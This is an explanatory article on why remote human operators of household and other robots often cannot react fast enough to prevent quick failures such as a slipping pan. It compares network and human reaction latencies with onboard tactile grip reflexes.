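# Robot failures that happen too fast for a remote human to prevent

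## Remote human help and the time it needs

In teleoperation, a person operates a robot from somewhere else. Darvish, Penco and colleagues write in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023) that it is especially valuable on construction sites, in chemical plants, in contaminated areas and in space, because it keeps people away from danger. Companies that sell robots for warehouses, shops and homes now use it to back up the robots' own software. The robots run on that software much of the time, and a remote person takes over or gives advice when it cannot handle a situation.

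Remote human help suits a robot that is stuck. It is much less clear that it suits a robot that is losing its grip on something, toppling over or swinging an arm towards someone's face, because these failures can be over in under a second. Whether the remote person can help depends on how long the failure takes to become irreversible and how long the person takes to act.

### Why companies keep people on call

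One of the clearest examples is NEO, a household robot from 1X, a robotics company in Palo Alto. NEO is a humanoid (a robot with two legs, two arms and roughly human proportions) and weighs 66 pounds (about 30 kilograms). In the launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (2025), Jang, Sleeper and Børnich priced it at $20,000, or $499 a month, and promised the first deliveries for 2026. In early November, Koetsier (2026) still called it "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, and according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*, 1X plans to deliver to its first private customers by the end of the year. Most of the public evidence about NEO therefore comes from demonstrations and from 1X itself.

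NEO works autonomously by default, according to 1X's product page, *NEO*. In Expert Mode, the owner books a session with a 1X employee, called an Expert, who remotely guides the robot through a chore it does not know. NEO learns from the session. The Experts wear virtual-reality headsets and hold two motion controllers, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that they connect only on request, that the owner can end a task at any time, and that the robot's ears light up blue when an operator has permission to take over.

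Early on, people did most of NEO's work. The humanoid robot performed none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it (Merritt, 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*).

In *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures*, an analysis for the market research firm ABI Research, Chowdhury (2025) attributes the commercial use of remote human help mainly to a lack of training data. Robots keep meeting situations their training didn't cover, and a person who can step in keeps the warehouse line moving or the customer happy. The interventions also supply corrective examples for later training, and a company can sell its hardware before the software is ready. Firms that make picking robots for warehouses, such as Plus One Robotics and Nomagic, advertise remote help openly. 1X and others present it as temporary, but Chowdhury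 suspects that the gaps in what a general-purpose robot can do may never fully close.

Nearly all of this concerns robots that stall or do a job badly. Preventing injury is a separate matter and needs its own evidence.

### Remote control, remote assistance and a stop button

The word "teleoperation" covers arrangements that behave very differently when something goes wrong.

In remote control, a person at a distance commands the robot's motion directly and continuously. Darvish and colleagues describe the chain for a humanoid:

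- Sensors or hand controllers measure what the operator does.
- Software maps the operator's movements onto the robot's body, a step that engineers call retargeting.
- A network carries the result to the robot, along with video and other feedback in the opposite direction.
- A control loop on the robot turns the operator's intentions into a position, speed or torque for each joint.

So even under remote control the robot does some of its own work, and nobody sets the torque of an ankle by hand. An Expert who moves NEO's arms through a headset and controllers is doing remote control in this sense. (1X's own vocabulary differs. It uses "Remote Control" for owners who pilot their NEO through a phone or headset, and writes that Experts "guide" or "supervise".)

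In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice, and the robot keeps control of its own motion. For example, an operator might look at a camera image and mark the drawer where the spoons go, and the robot then plans and makes the movement itself. Chowdhury makes nearly the same distinction between teleoperation, meaning real-time control, and "telecommand", in which a person gives a partly autonomous robot occasional directions. The robot maker Agility Robotics compares this to a horse and its rider.

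Late advice from a remote human makes the robot wait, provided it can wait safely. When the human is controlling the robot remotely, a delay disrupts the movement itself, because the robot is still following a command that suited the scene a moment earlier.

A person standing beside the robot with a stop button has no network delay, and can see the whole room and hear a grinding joint. They still need time to notice the problem and press the button, and the machine needs time to stop. But the button can only stop the robot, which does not always help. If a glass is already sliding out of the robot's hand, freezing the hand will not recover it. Somebody also has to stand there and pay attention, which remote operation is supposed to make unnecessary.

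Automatic protection can be onboard or off-board. An onboard function senses, decides and acts entirely on the robot, with no network link. Part of an off-board function runs elsewhere, for example on ceiling cameras and a computer in the building.

### Failure, harm and the time test

A failure is an event in which the robot stops doing what its task requires. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary entry *hazard*. In the commission's online dictionary, Electropedia's *harm* (2013) includes damage to property and the environment as well as injury to people. The machinery standard ISO 12100 counts only physical injury and damage to health, as Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) explains. The commission's broader definition fits a household robot better, since a flooded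 kitchen is a loss even if nobody is hurt. It also makes severity matter more, because it covers both a chipped bowl and a broken foot. ISO 12100 handles severity through risk, which combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be.

A robot can fail without creating a hazard, for example when it cannot find a drawer. A hazard can also exist before anything has failed, as when a robot holds a heavy pan at chest height with a perfect grip.

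Two durations decide whether protection can work:

- Time-to-harm runs from the first detectable sign of a failure to the moment after which nothing can prevent the harm.
- Response time runs from that same first sign until a protective action takes physical effect. It includes sensing, transmission, decision and stopping.

A protective function can prevent a harm only if its worst-case response time is shorter than the shortest credible time-to-harm. For a remote person, the response time is a sum:

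*response time = sensing + latency to the operator + the operator's decision and movement + latency back to the robot + the robot's own time to stop or change its motion*

Each latency here is the time a signal takes to travel in one direction. An onboard function's response time includes no latency terms and no human term, which is most of its advantage over remote help.

The test compares extremes because averages can hide the dangerous cases. Suppose an operator needs 0.5 seconds on average and a certain failure leaves 0.8 seconds on average. The protection will still sometimes fail if one response in twenty takes 2 seconds, because the video froze or the operator glanced away, and some of the failures leave only 0.3 seconds. The test is worded "only if" because a response must be right as well as fast. Passing it therefore doesn't make a function adequate, but failing it rules out relying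 on the function to prevent that harm.

Car engineers use a measure similar to time-to-harm, called the fault tolerant time interval. ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines it as the minimum time from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event. Safety mechanisms have to detect the fault and react within that interval. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019) treats the interval as a way to judge whether a safety design is viable, and says the standard gives very little guidance on how to divide it up. According to *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024), engineers can record definitively when a fault occurs, but current practice relies on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins. Estimating the "shortest credible" time-to-harm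 of a robot in a kitchen also relies on subjective judgement, probably more heavily, because kitchens vary more than brake circuits do.

The automotive interval is measured from the fault, whereas time-to-harm is measured from the later point when the failure becomes detectable. The difference is large for robots. The rubber on a robot's fingertip may wear smooth over several months without any consequence until the robot picks up a wet glass. If no sensor or inspection could reveal the wear, nobody could have used those months to act, and time-to-harm began only when the glass began to slip.

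Better sensors allow more time to respond, because a skin that registers sideways force at the fingertips can detect a slip before a camera shows anything. A remote operator benefits only if the signal reaches them in a form they can use. Road to VR guesses that NEO's operators probably work from visual cues alone, and compares this to pouring wine with numb hands. Such an operator loses the time between the first sign of a slip at the fingertip and the first visible movement.

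In some cases, the first sign of a failure appears too late for any response to prevent the harm. Only measures taken beforehand can help, such as using a lighter arm, moving it more slowly or prohibiting the task.

### A drawer and a pan

Two failures of the same household robot show how far apart the times can lie.

In the first, NEO stands in the kitchen with a clean spoon, cannot work out which drawer it belongs in, and asks for help. A ten-minute wait may annoy the owner but does no other harm. The robot has to keep its balance while it waits, and its battery lasts about four hours, but these limits leave plenty of time for an Expert to answer. An Expert who answers after five minutes still solves the problem completely. Remote assistance is enough because the Expert only has to identify the drawer, and the robot can do the rest. If no Expert is free until the next day, the robot can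 leave the spoon on the worktop.

In the second, NEO carries a full pan of water across the room. The pan and its three litres of water weigh perhaps 4 or 5 kilograms, well within the arm payload of 18 pounds (8 kilograms) that 1X lists. The handle is wet and starts to slide through NEO's fingers.

The harm happens when the pan lands on a tile or a foot, but the time-to-harm ends earlier, at about the moment when the fingers can no longer close on the handle. After that, the pan is in free fall and tightening the grip achieves nothing. A fall from a worktop 0.9 metres high takes about 0.43 seconds. Darvish and colleagues put human reaction time to something seen at roughly 250 to 300 milliseconds. Even if the operator could use the whole fall to respond, and the network had no delay, the pan would drop 30 to 45 centimetres before the operator's hand began to move. Real networks, cameras and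 motors add further delay.

In July 2026, 1X announced new robot hands designed to catch this kind of failure without human help. Their skin measures pressure, contact location and shear, the sideways force that changes as an object starts to slide. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) describes the aim as feeling a slip begin and re-gripping "before it finishes". The announcement gives no reaction time or success rate, so it shows what the hands are designed to do but little about how well they do it. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) is similarly cautious about what a polished clip can prove, and points out that 1X still offers Expert Mode, in which a person handles unfamiliar chores. The hands could complement this mode by responding to slips that happen too quickly for a person to prevent. The physics of the slip determines how much warning the hand gets.

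A simpler protection against the worst version of the accident is to keep the robot from handling dangerous objects. Road to VR reports that Bernt Børnich, the chief executive of 1X, has said that NEO does not pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. Such a rule removes the hazard in advance, so a remote human does not have to intervene in time. But the rule does not cover a pan of cold water, and it works only if the robot or the Expert recognises that a pan is hot.

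Dropping the pan can also cause a later harm, which a remote person could easily prevent even though they could not have prevented the immediate one. The spill leaves water on the floor, and somebody may come in and slip on it a few minutes later. If an Expert is connected, they can see the puddle, warn the household and steer the robot around it.

### The claim of instant intervention

Chowdhury is more confident about remote help, writing that if a robot's AI misbehaves, "a human can intervene instantly". The claim is modest in context, since the examples are keeping production on track and saving a dinner from burning. There are minutes of warning before a dinner burns, so a delay of several seconds makes practically no difference.

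The recommendations go further, describing a remote operator who can immediately resolve both safety events and performance problems, and advising executives to market teleoperation as a "safety guarantee". Such a guarantee would cover every kind of failure, including fast ones such as falls, and Merritt mentions that NEO sometimes falls over.

Chowdhury also writes that reliable teleoperation at scale needs ultra-low latency, high bandwidth and minimal packet loss. The speed of an intervention therefore depends on the network, and any guarantee of a fast response has to hold even when the connection is poor. There may also be nobody watching. The ABI analysis describes a member of the 1X team on standby, ready to "jump into" the robot, whereas 1X describes supervision at scheduled times. If a pan slips when no session is booked, a human Expert's response time includes finding out that something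 has happened, putting on a headset and connecting.

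## How long a remote human takes to act

Most published timings of remote operators come from robotaxis, remotely driven cars and trucks, and laboratory humanoids. A remotely operated robot in a kitchen would have much the same delays, including the operator's reaction time.

The sum in the previous section treated the operator as a single term. It helps to split that term in two, because an operator can be slow to notice a problem and quick to deal with it, or the reverse:

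*response time = sensing and encoding + travel to the operator + noticing + deciding + travel back + the robot's own response*

- Sensing and encoding covers the camera, the compression of the video, and the work of unpacking it and drawing it on the operator's screen.
- Travel to the operator and travel back are the two one-way latencies of the network.
- Noticing lasts from the moment the picture appears until the operator realises that something is wrong.
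- Deciding includes choosing what to do and starting to move a hand.
- The robot's own response lasts from the arrival of the command until it has a physical effect, such as a stop.

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) contains a similar formula for teleoperated robots, without the human terms. The formula uses the response time of the slowest body part that the task needs, since a fast hand doesn't help until the arm is in position. The paper also recommends measuring the delay until the robot actually moves, because the software's running time can be a small part of it. For example, in *MIRROR* (2026), which describes a humanoid that copies a person's movements from a camera, commands reached the robot after about 55 milliseconds (ms) on average. But in a frame-by-frame check of video, the robot moved about 170 ms after the person, or 250 ms with a different controller.

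### Cameras, screens and motors

Engineers who work on remote driving often measure the whole path from the camera lens to the operator's screen, and call it glass-to-glass latency. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured it on a Kia Soul connected to a commercial 5G network in Luxembourg. They pointed the car's camera at a running clock, put the operator's screen next to the clock, and filmed both. The picture on the screen was 202 ms old on average, and sometimes more than 300 ms old. (They put the accuracy of the method at around 50 ms.)

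Sending a command to the car and receiving its reply took 47 ms in total. If each direction takes half of that, the network accounts for roughly 23 ms of the 202 ms delay, and the camera, compression and display account for most of the rest. This split is rough because video contains much more data than a steering command. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports a larger delay of about 413 ms in a driving simulator in Munich, before the researchers added any network delay.

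Motors add their own lag. In the Luxembourg car, the steering could take up to 750 ms to follow a command, network included. Humanoids vary widely:

- *ExtremControl* (2026) reports one of the fastest systems, in which the robot moves 54 to 64 ms after the operator. The joints need about 46 ms of that to catch up with their targets.
- *Teleopit* (2026) reports 50 to 150 ms over Wi-Fi.
- *Cybernetic Android Avatar "Yui"* (2026) reports 380 ms for the jaw of a remotely operated android and 870 ms for lifting its arm, with another 450 ms for the video.

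Even with no reaction time, an operator who saw something through Yui's cameras and raised an arm would be 1.3 seconds late. This delay applies to a robot following a person's movements. A plain stop command can skip some of the processing, but the robot then needs time to come to rest.

### What the robotaxi companies reported

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies about the staff who help their self-driving vehicles remotely, mostly by giving advice rather than driving. His office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which includes the one-way latencies the companies supplied.

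| Company | One-way latency |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Median of 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | 200 ms |
| Zoox | Worst case 333 ms |
| Aurora | No figure |
| Tesla | No figure |

The figures are hard to compare because Waymo gave a median, May Mobility a typical range, and Zoox only a worst case. It is also unclear how many of them include delays from the camera and video compression. Motional's figures differ by direction, probably because video travels one way and short messages travel the other.

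The senator had asked a broader question, covering both the time from a vehicle's request until a human begins to deal with it and the time from the human's input until the vehicle acts. *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gave no number and stated that a truck's safety should not depend on whether anyone replies. Waymo's letter defined latency as transmission time only, excluding the time to assign, review and answer a request. The same letter stated that the complete exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If that means three seconds, the two trips across the network from a US centre make up a tenth of it.

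Waymo's public post *Advice, not control* (2026) compares the speed of the company's connection to the blink of an eye. That is a fair description of the connection, but a passenger who needs help waits for the whole exchange with a remote agent. About 70 agents are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. They respond when a car sends a request rather than watching particular cars, and the car has usually worked out the answer itself before an agent replies.

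### A best case of 0.55 seconds

In a favourable case, the remote operator is already connected and watching, and the network delay matches Waymo's median from a US centre.

Laboratory tests of simple reaction time, in which people press a button as soon as they see a signal, can provide an estimate of the human part of the delay. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 adults aged 18 to 65, who clicked a mouse whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average reaction time was 231 ms, or 213 ms after correcting for equipment delays. Woods and colleagues also list other large studies, with averages from 233 to nearly 400 ms. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, the healthy comparison group had a median reaction time of 250 ms to a visual signal and 209 ms to a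 sound. A value of 250 ms is reasonable for an alert person, though slightly faster than many of the studies found.

The sum is then:

*0.15 s to the operator + 0.25 s reaction + 0.15 s back = 0.55 s*

At that point the command has reached the robot, which has not yet begun to respond. The figure depends on several assumptions, nearly all of them favourable to the operator:

- The failure is visible on camera from its first sign, and the operator is looking at the right part of the picture.
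- The 150 ms to the operator includes all the camera and video delay. If it covers only the network, the true figure is higher.
- Both directions take 150 ms, with no lost data and no frozen picture. Waymo's figure is a median, so half of its transmissions are slower.
- The operator expects a signal, has a finger on the control and has only one possible response.
- The robot's own response adds nothing.

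This operator cannot prevent a failure that becomes irreversible within 0.55 seconds, such as the slipping pan, whose fall takes 0.43 seconds.

Other networks change the result somewhat. With the same reaction time, Motional's latencies give 0.63 seconds and those of Waymo's overseas centres give 0.75 seconds. May Mobility's best figure gives 0.45 seconds if it holds in both directions, and its worst gives 1.25 seconds. For the Luxembourg car, the command arrives after about 0.48 seconds, but the steering could bring the total to 1.2 seconds.

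The operator may also need more than one command. Even if the robot moves the instant the first command arrives, the operator cannot see the result until 0.70 seconds after the first sign. A correction based on that picture reaches the robot at 1.10 seconds, and each further correction adds another 0.55 seconds. This delay matters a great deal for tasks like regrasping a sliding object, but much less for pressing stop.

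The reaction time is probably the weakest assumption. Woods and colleagues' participants had practised, knew that a signal would come within a second or two, and did not have to choose between responses. They still failed to respond to about 3% of the signals within a second. A robot operator has to tell a slipping object from an ordinary grip adjustment, perhaps after an hour without a failure, and then choose a response.

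Experience does not necessarily make people step in sooner. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored tunnels. Each person could intervene once per mission, by marking a point for the robot to drive to. Novices intervened earliest, while people with more experience held back because they knew the robot well enough to let it try to recover by itself. Only five participants counted as experienced, and the failures were slow enough that the researchers' benchmark for a well-timed intervention was ten seconds after the robot got stuck. Waiting to see whether a robot recovers is sensible when it is stuck, but would leave no time to intervene when it is falling over.

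### An operator who is not watching

Research on partly automated cars gives a sense of how long people need to take over when they have not been driving. The driver sits in the car, so there is no network delay. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when nothing was urgent. The researchers argued that designers should look at this range rather than the average, for much the same reason that the time test uses worst cases.

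Researchers at Newcastle University ran a comparable experiment with a remote driver. *Quantifying the Remote Driver's Interaction with 5G-Enabled Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a 40-tonne electric truck that drove itself between a Nissan factory and a logistics company in north-east England. The remote driver sat at a workstation linked to the truck by 5G. At certain points the truck needed a decision on whether to proceed. If its software reached a limit, it stopped and signalled the remote driver to take over.

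The researchers compared two conditions. The remote driver either watched the screens continuously, with hands off the wheel, or read from a hand-held tablet until a request arrived. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when the driver first moved or spoke, and when the driver made a decision or began to drive.

| Time from receiving the request | Watching | Reading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First movement or word | 2.9 s | 8.2 s | 5.3 s |
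| Decision | 6.1 s | 10.3 s | 4.2 s |

Both rows start from the same request, so the two differences overlap and do not add up to 9.5 seconds.

Newcastle University's press release *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers' reaction time* (2024) presents the 5.3 seconds as an average for remote drivers, but that average seems to come from one person. An earlier report on the project, *D33.4 Evaluation Report* (Li, Edwards and colleagues, 2022), contains the same timings to the millisecond and states that the data came from a single remote driver, who did one trial in each condition. Some of the delay came from putting down the tablet, and the driver had little reason to hurry because the truck had already stopped. The experiment therefore cannot show how long a typical remote driver would take, or how long this one would take in an emergency. It is better evidence that a response can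 easily take several seconds, which the Southampton results for in-car drivers support.

The truck's driver had one advantage that a household robot's operator might not have, because the truck signaled that it needed help. A robot that has not detected that its grip is slipping sends no such signal.

Inattention may be common among remote operators. Phil Blythe, one of the Newcastle researchers, expects a single remote driver to oversee several trucks, and Waymo's agents already wait in a common pool to help whichever car next needs it. People in these jobs start with little or no knowledge of the scene, which makes them more like the driver with the tablet than the one watching the screens. For *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, Hardin, Salvini and colleagues surveyed 16 working remote drivers and interviewed four. One interviewee could not imagine swapping drivers while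 a car was moving, because it takes time to get one's bearings.

However, when Hardin and colleagues asked about feeling disengaged in the same interviews, the drivers said they never felt this way. They were driving continuously, which suggests that the long delays come from being on standby rather than from working remotely. A company could keep its operators' delays close to the best case by having them control the robots all the time, but it would then need one operator for every robot.

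### What a perfect network would save

Imagine a network that delivers every signal instantly. Compared with 150 ms in each direction, it saves 0.3 seconds, whoever the operator is. The Newcastle times exclude the network, so the same 0.3 seconds can go on top of them:

| Operator | Network with 150 ms each way | Perfect network | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, with a finger on the button | 0.55 s | 0.25 s | 55% |
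| Watching the truck, first movement | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 9% |
| Watching the truck, decision | 6.4 s | 6.1 s | 5% |
| Reading, first movement | 8.5 s | 8.2 s | 4% |
| Reading, decision | 10.6 s | 10.3 s | 3% |

The improvement is large for an alert operator but hardly matters for anyone else. An alert operator could then prevent some failures that take between a quarter and half a second, at least if the robot can respond almost immediately.

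Even the 0.3 seconds may be optimistic, because an instant network would not remove the delay from cameras, compression and screens. In the Luxembourg car, it would have removed about 47 ms from a total of roughly 475 ms, so faster video processing would have helped that operator more than faster 5G.

A perfect network would cut May Mobility's worst case from 1.25 seconds to 0.25, and it would never freeze or drop out. These improvements matter more than a lower median time because a protective function has to pass the time test in its worst case.

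The largest time savings would have to come from the human part of the delay. An alarm could help an operator who is looking elsewhere, and people react to sounds about 40 ms faster than to pictures. But the robot can only raise an alarm about a failure it has detected, and once it has detected a slip, it may be able to tighten its grip without waiting at least half a second for an instruction. The operator is still useful when the robot can detect a problem but can't determine how to fix it, provided there is enough time for the operator to respond.

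## Slips, drops and jammed contacts

A robot's fingers hold an object by friction, and friction has a limit. *The role of skin mechanics in contact force variation* (2026) gives the limit for human fingers, and the same rule works for robot ones:

*load force < coefficient of friction × grip force*

The load force is whatever pulls the object along the surface of the fingers, usually its weight. The grip force is the combined pressure of all the fingers. The coefficient of friction depends on the two surfaces and is often lower when they are wet.

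The 4.5-kilogram pan of water from the first section weighs about 44 newtons (N). With a friction coefficient of 0.5, the fingers have to press with at least 88 N in total. If water on the handle halves the coefficient, they need at least 176 N. A grip that held the pan when the handle was dry can therefore fail when it is wet, even if the fingers press just as hard.

### From a partial slip to a drop

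*Neurophysiology of slip sensation and grip reaction* (Zangrandi, D'Alonzo and colleagues, 2021) describes how a human fingertip loses its grip in stages as the load grows. At first the whole contact sticks. Then its outer edge starts to slide while the centre still holds, which is called incipient slip. The sliding zone spreads inwards until the whole contact is sliding, which is full slip. Friction then drops, because surfaces resist less when sliding than at rest. The object speeds up, and a grip force that would have been just enough to hold it can no longer stop it.

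For a robot with a sensitive enough skin, incipient slip is the first detectable sign of failure, so time-to-harm starts there. *Evetac*, by Funk, Helmut and colleagues, cites earlier research that found signs of incipient slip up to 30 ms before the slip itself. This warning is probably longer when the load grows slowly, as when somebody fills a cup the robot is holding, and close to zero when somebody knocks the object.

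After that, the time depends on how fast the object accelerates. An object in free fall drops a distance *d* in √(2*d*/*g*), where *g* is 9.81 m/s². It clears a 2 cm fingertip in 64 ms, after which the gripper can no longer hold it. From a height of 1 metre, it reaches the floor in 0.45 seconds, while the best-case remote command takes 0.55 seconds to arrive.

Many slips are slower than this because the fingers are still pressing. If friction carries a share *r* of the weight, the time to clear the fingertip becomes 64 ms / √(1 − *r*):

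| Share of the weight that friction still carries | Time to slide 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0% (free fall) | 64 ms |
| 50% | 90 ms |
| 90% | 202 ms |
| 99% | 639 ms |

A remote command would reach the robot while the object was still sliding only if friction still supported almost 99% of the object's weight. The fingers would then need more time to close.

A slightly slower reaction can let a slipping object slide much further. Damian, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *The role of quantitative information about slip and grip force*, modelled an object sliding down the palm of a prosthetic hand. In their equations, the time needed to stop the object is proportional to the user's reaction time, and the distance it slides grows with the square of that time. Suppose friction supports half the object's weight at first, and the tighter grip then slows the object at the same rate as it had sped up. The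 object slides 12 mm in total if the grip tightens after 50 ms, but would need 49 mm to stop if the grip tightens after 100 ms, which is more than twice the length of the fingertip.

### The human grip reflex

Objects slip in human hands too, and human nerves are fairly slow. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a person's grip force rises about 74 ms (± 9 ms) after a tiny slip. This reflex depends mainly on sensation in the skin, since numbing the fingertips delays and weakens it.

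For *High-resolution imaging of skin deformation* (2021), Delhaye, Jarocka and colleagues recorded from single nerve fibres while a transparent surface slid against a fingertip. They found that all the touch fibres responded to slip. The fibres respond at different stages, though. Zangrandi and colleagues explain that the fibres that end in Meissner's corpuscles, just under the skin's surface, respond to partial slips early enough to trigger the reflex. Fibres from the deeper Pacinian corpuscles respond to vibration, mostly once the whole contact is sliding.

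After a sudden pull on the object, a spinal reflex activates the muscles within 25 to 50 ms. A second reaction, which also involves the brain, follows at 50 to 70 ms. Voluntary reactions start only after 100 ms.

Muscles then need time to produce force. In *Grip Stabilization through Independent Finger Tactile Feedback Control*, Veiga, Edin and Peters (2020) put the start of the force response at 60 to 80 ms and say a substantial force takes at least 50 to 100 ms to build up. If these intervals are consecutive, an object in free fall would drop 6 to 16 cm over their combined length. They conclude that these delays are too long to save a stable grasp once full slip has begun.

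The reflex is only part of what keeps people from dropping things. Zangrandi and colleagues report that people normally grip 10% to 40% harder than they need to, and that they tighten in advance when they expect a load, for example while someone pours water into their cup. In *Grip force control under sudden change of friction* (2024), participants tightened their grip when the surface of the object they were holding suddenly became more slippery, even though the object had not moved.

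### From touch sensor to tighter grip

A robot's version of the reflex is a short control loop. A sensor in the fingertip measures pressure, vibration or the stretching of a soft surface, a program checks whether the pattern indicates slip, and if so, a controller closes the fingers. The loop can work without identifying the object.

Evetac, one of the fastest designs, has a soft gel fingertip with printed dots and an event camera behind the gel. Each pixel in the camera registers only changes in brightness. When an object drags on the gel, the dots shift. A small neural network estimates the probability of slip 1,000 times a second from roughly the last 50 ms of data. The grip controller runs 500 times a second and closes the gripper a little further if a slip has occurred since its previous check. These rates are for the software, and the fingers take longer to close.

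To test the reflex, Funk and colleagues had a robot arm close its gripper too lightly to lift the object, then start lifting anyway, so the reflex had to tighten the grip in time. Afterwards the gripper loosened until the object slipped, and had to catch it again. The robot completed both parts in 92% of trials with objects new to the network, and most objects moved less than 1 cm. Both failures during lifting involved the lightest objects, perhaps because they pressed too weakly on the gel. Four more failures involved a cone, which the gripper held upside down.

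*A Bio-Inspired Slip Detection and Reflex-Like Suppression Method for Robotic Manipulators* reports a response time of under 85 ms, close to that of a human. The method converts the object's motion into spikes, brief pulses like those in a nerve fibre, which make the fingers tighten. When the experimenters made objects heavier, suddenly or gradually, in 80% of trials the controller stopped the slip before the object was lost. A response of 85 ms is too slow to catch an object in free fall but just fast enough if half the object's weight is still supported, so some losses are unsurprising.

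Newer detectors are faster. *SlipSense* (Jian, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a dense pressure sensor with an accelerometer that measures vibration. The pressure sensor can confuse a change of grip with a slip, while the accelerometer also picks up shaking from the gripper's motors. With both, the system detected 76% of slips within 23.1 ms. The late detections were mostly of very slow slips, which leave the most time to respond.

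Jian and colleagues then had four people pull at ten unfamiliar objects in a robot hand. The system detected the slip in all 100 trials and kept hold of the object in 95. The grip reached its peak force about 50 ms after detection. Adding detection times from a different gripper gives an estimate of roughly 75 ms from the start of most slips to peak force, by which time a human grip has only begun to tighten. They have yet to measure how well detection works while the robot moves its arm, and a walking humanoid would add vibrations of its own.

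### A detour through another computer

A fast sensor helps little if its data reaches the motors slowly. In *Reactive Slip Control in Multifingered Grasping*, Ayral, Aloui and Grossard (2026) detected the start of a slip in recorded signals in about 20 ms. In live tests, however, the detector ran outside the hand's controller and received its data in chunks, which raised the delay to 100 to 400 ms. The reflex still stopped the objects, but only after they had slid 3 to 20 mm. Ayral and colleagues expect a properly integrated version to reduce the delay to about 30 ms.

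In *Near-sensor Computing for Rapid Visuotactile Perception*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a robot finger that pulls back when a pin presses into it. The finger moved 28 ms after contact when a chip beside the sensor made the decision, and 170 ms after contact when the images went to a PC. The two versions also used different sensors, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the delay caused by using the PC. Still, the motor accounted for 18 of the 28 ms, so faster computing could save at most another 10 ms.

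None of these delays involved a long-distance network or a person, so even a short cable to a computer in the same room is not necessarily good enough. Evetac's software ran on a desktop PC, and Jian and colleagues timed theirs on a workstation, so neither system was strictly onboard. Their neural networks need only about 0.1 and 2.3 ms per decision on that hardware, so running them entirely on the robot is plausible.

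### A reflex beneath a remote operator

Remote control and grip reflexes can work together. *Fast Reflexive Grasping with a Proprioceptive Teleoperation Platform* (SaLoutos, Stanger-Jones and Kim, 2022) describes a pair of arms built at MIT. A person moved the first arm while watching through a camera. The second arm copied the movement, did the grasping and ran two reflexes.

The first corrects a bad grasp. If the fingers touch an object off-centre, the gripper opens slightly, shifts and closes again on opposite sides of it. The researchers set this movement to take 150 ms, so that figure is not a reaction time to a slip. The gripper sometimes needs more than one attempt. In a test with a fixed ball, the median time from first contact to final grasp was 0.55 seconds, which is by coincidence the same as the best-case time for a remote command.

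The second reflex measures the sideways force on the fingertips and sets the grip force about 60% above the minimum needed to prevent slipping, a larger margin than people usually keep. While someone filled a water bottle held in the gripper, the operator's squeeze stayed constant, and by the end the reflex supplied nearly half of the grip force.

With both reflexes on, novices' grasp success rate rose from 47% to 98%, and the average time to pick up and place an object fell from 5.0 to 3.7 seconds. The operator still chose the object and moved the arm to it. In a later MIT gripper, which Tech Briefs described in August 2023, an automatic planner did both, and the reflexes handled the last centimetre.

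A remote person would find it hard to set the right grip force even with plenty of time. Damian and colleagues showed seven volunteers a sliding object on a screen and asked them to set the grip force with a joystick. The object moved slowly, giving them between 2.4 and 12 seconds to respond. When the screen showed only the speed of the slip, the volunteers gripped too hard in 24% to 51% of the later trials, depending on the speed. The joystick did not move a real hand, so they could not watch the object respond, which probably made the task harder.

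### Where grip reflexes fail

The simplest failure comes from too little friction. Each finger of the MIT gripper can press with about 50 N. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, two fingers can hold about 5 kilograms. If soap halves the coefficient, they can hold only about 2.5 kilograms, no matter how fast the reflex is. The robot may also misjudge the friction. SaLoutos and colleagues warn that grasps begin to fail when the estimate is near or above the true value.

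Squeezing can also dislodge the object. In all five losses in the SlipSense trials, the system correctly detected the slip, but the hand was holding a cable near the edge of a sensor, and the fingers pushed it out as they closed. With three or more fingers, squeezing equally can also shift the object, so Ayral and colleagues calculate a separate force for each finger.

The force needed to hold a fragile object can be close to the force that crushes it. *TactileReflex* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of a controller on disposable plastic cups with walls 0.3 to 0.5 mm thick, with five trials per version of lifting, pulling and pushing a cup. No version dropped a cup, but the version with only the anti-slip reflex crushed the cup in all five trials. It tightened the grip at every disturbance and never loosened it, so the force climbed to its maximum. Only the full version,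 which also loosened the grip when the load fell and backed off above a force limit, kept all five cups intact.

The full controller also succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts to pour water, while a fixed grip failed all 10. The controller updates only about 12 times a second and took 170 to 340 ms to respond to a slip, several times longer than the human reflex. That was fast enough for a light cup that slid gradually, but it would be far too slow for an object in free fall.

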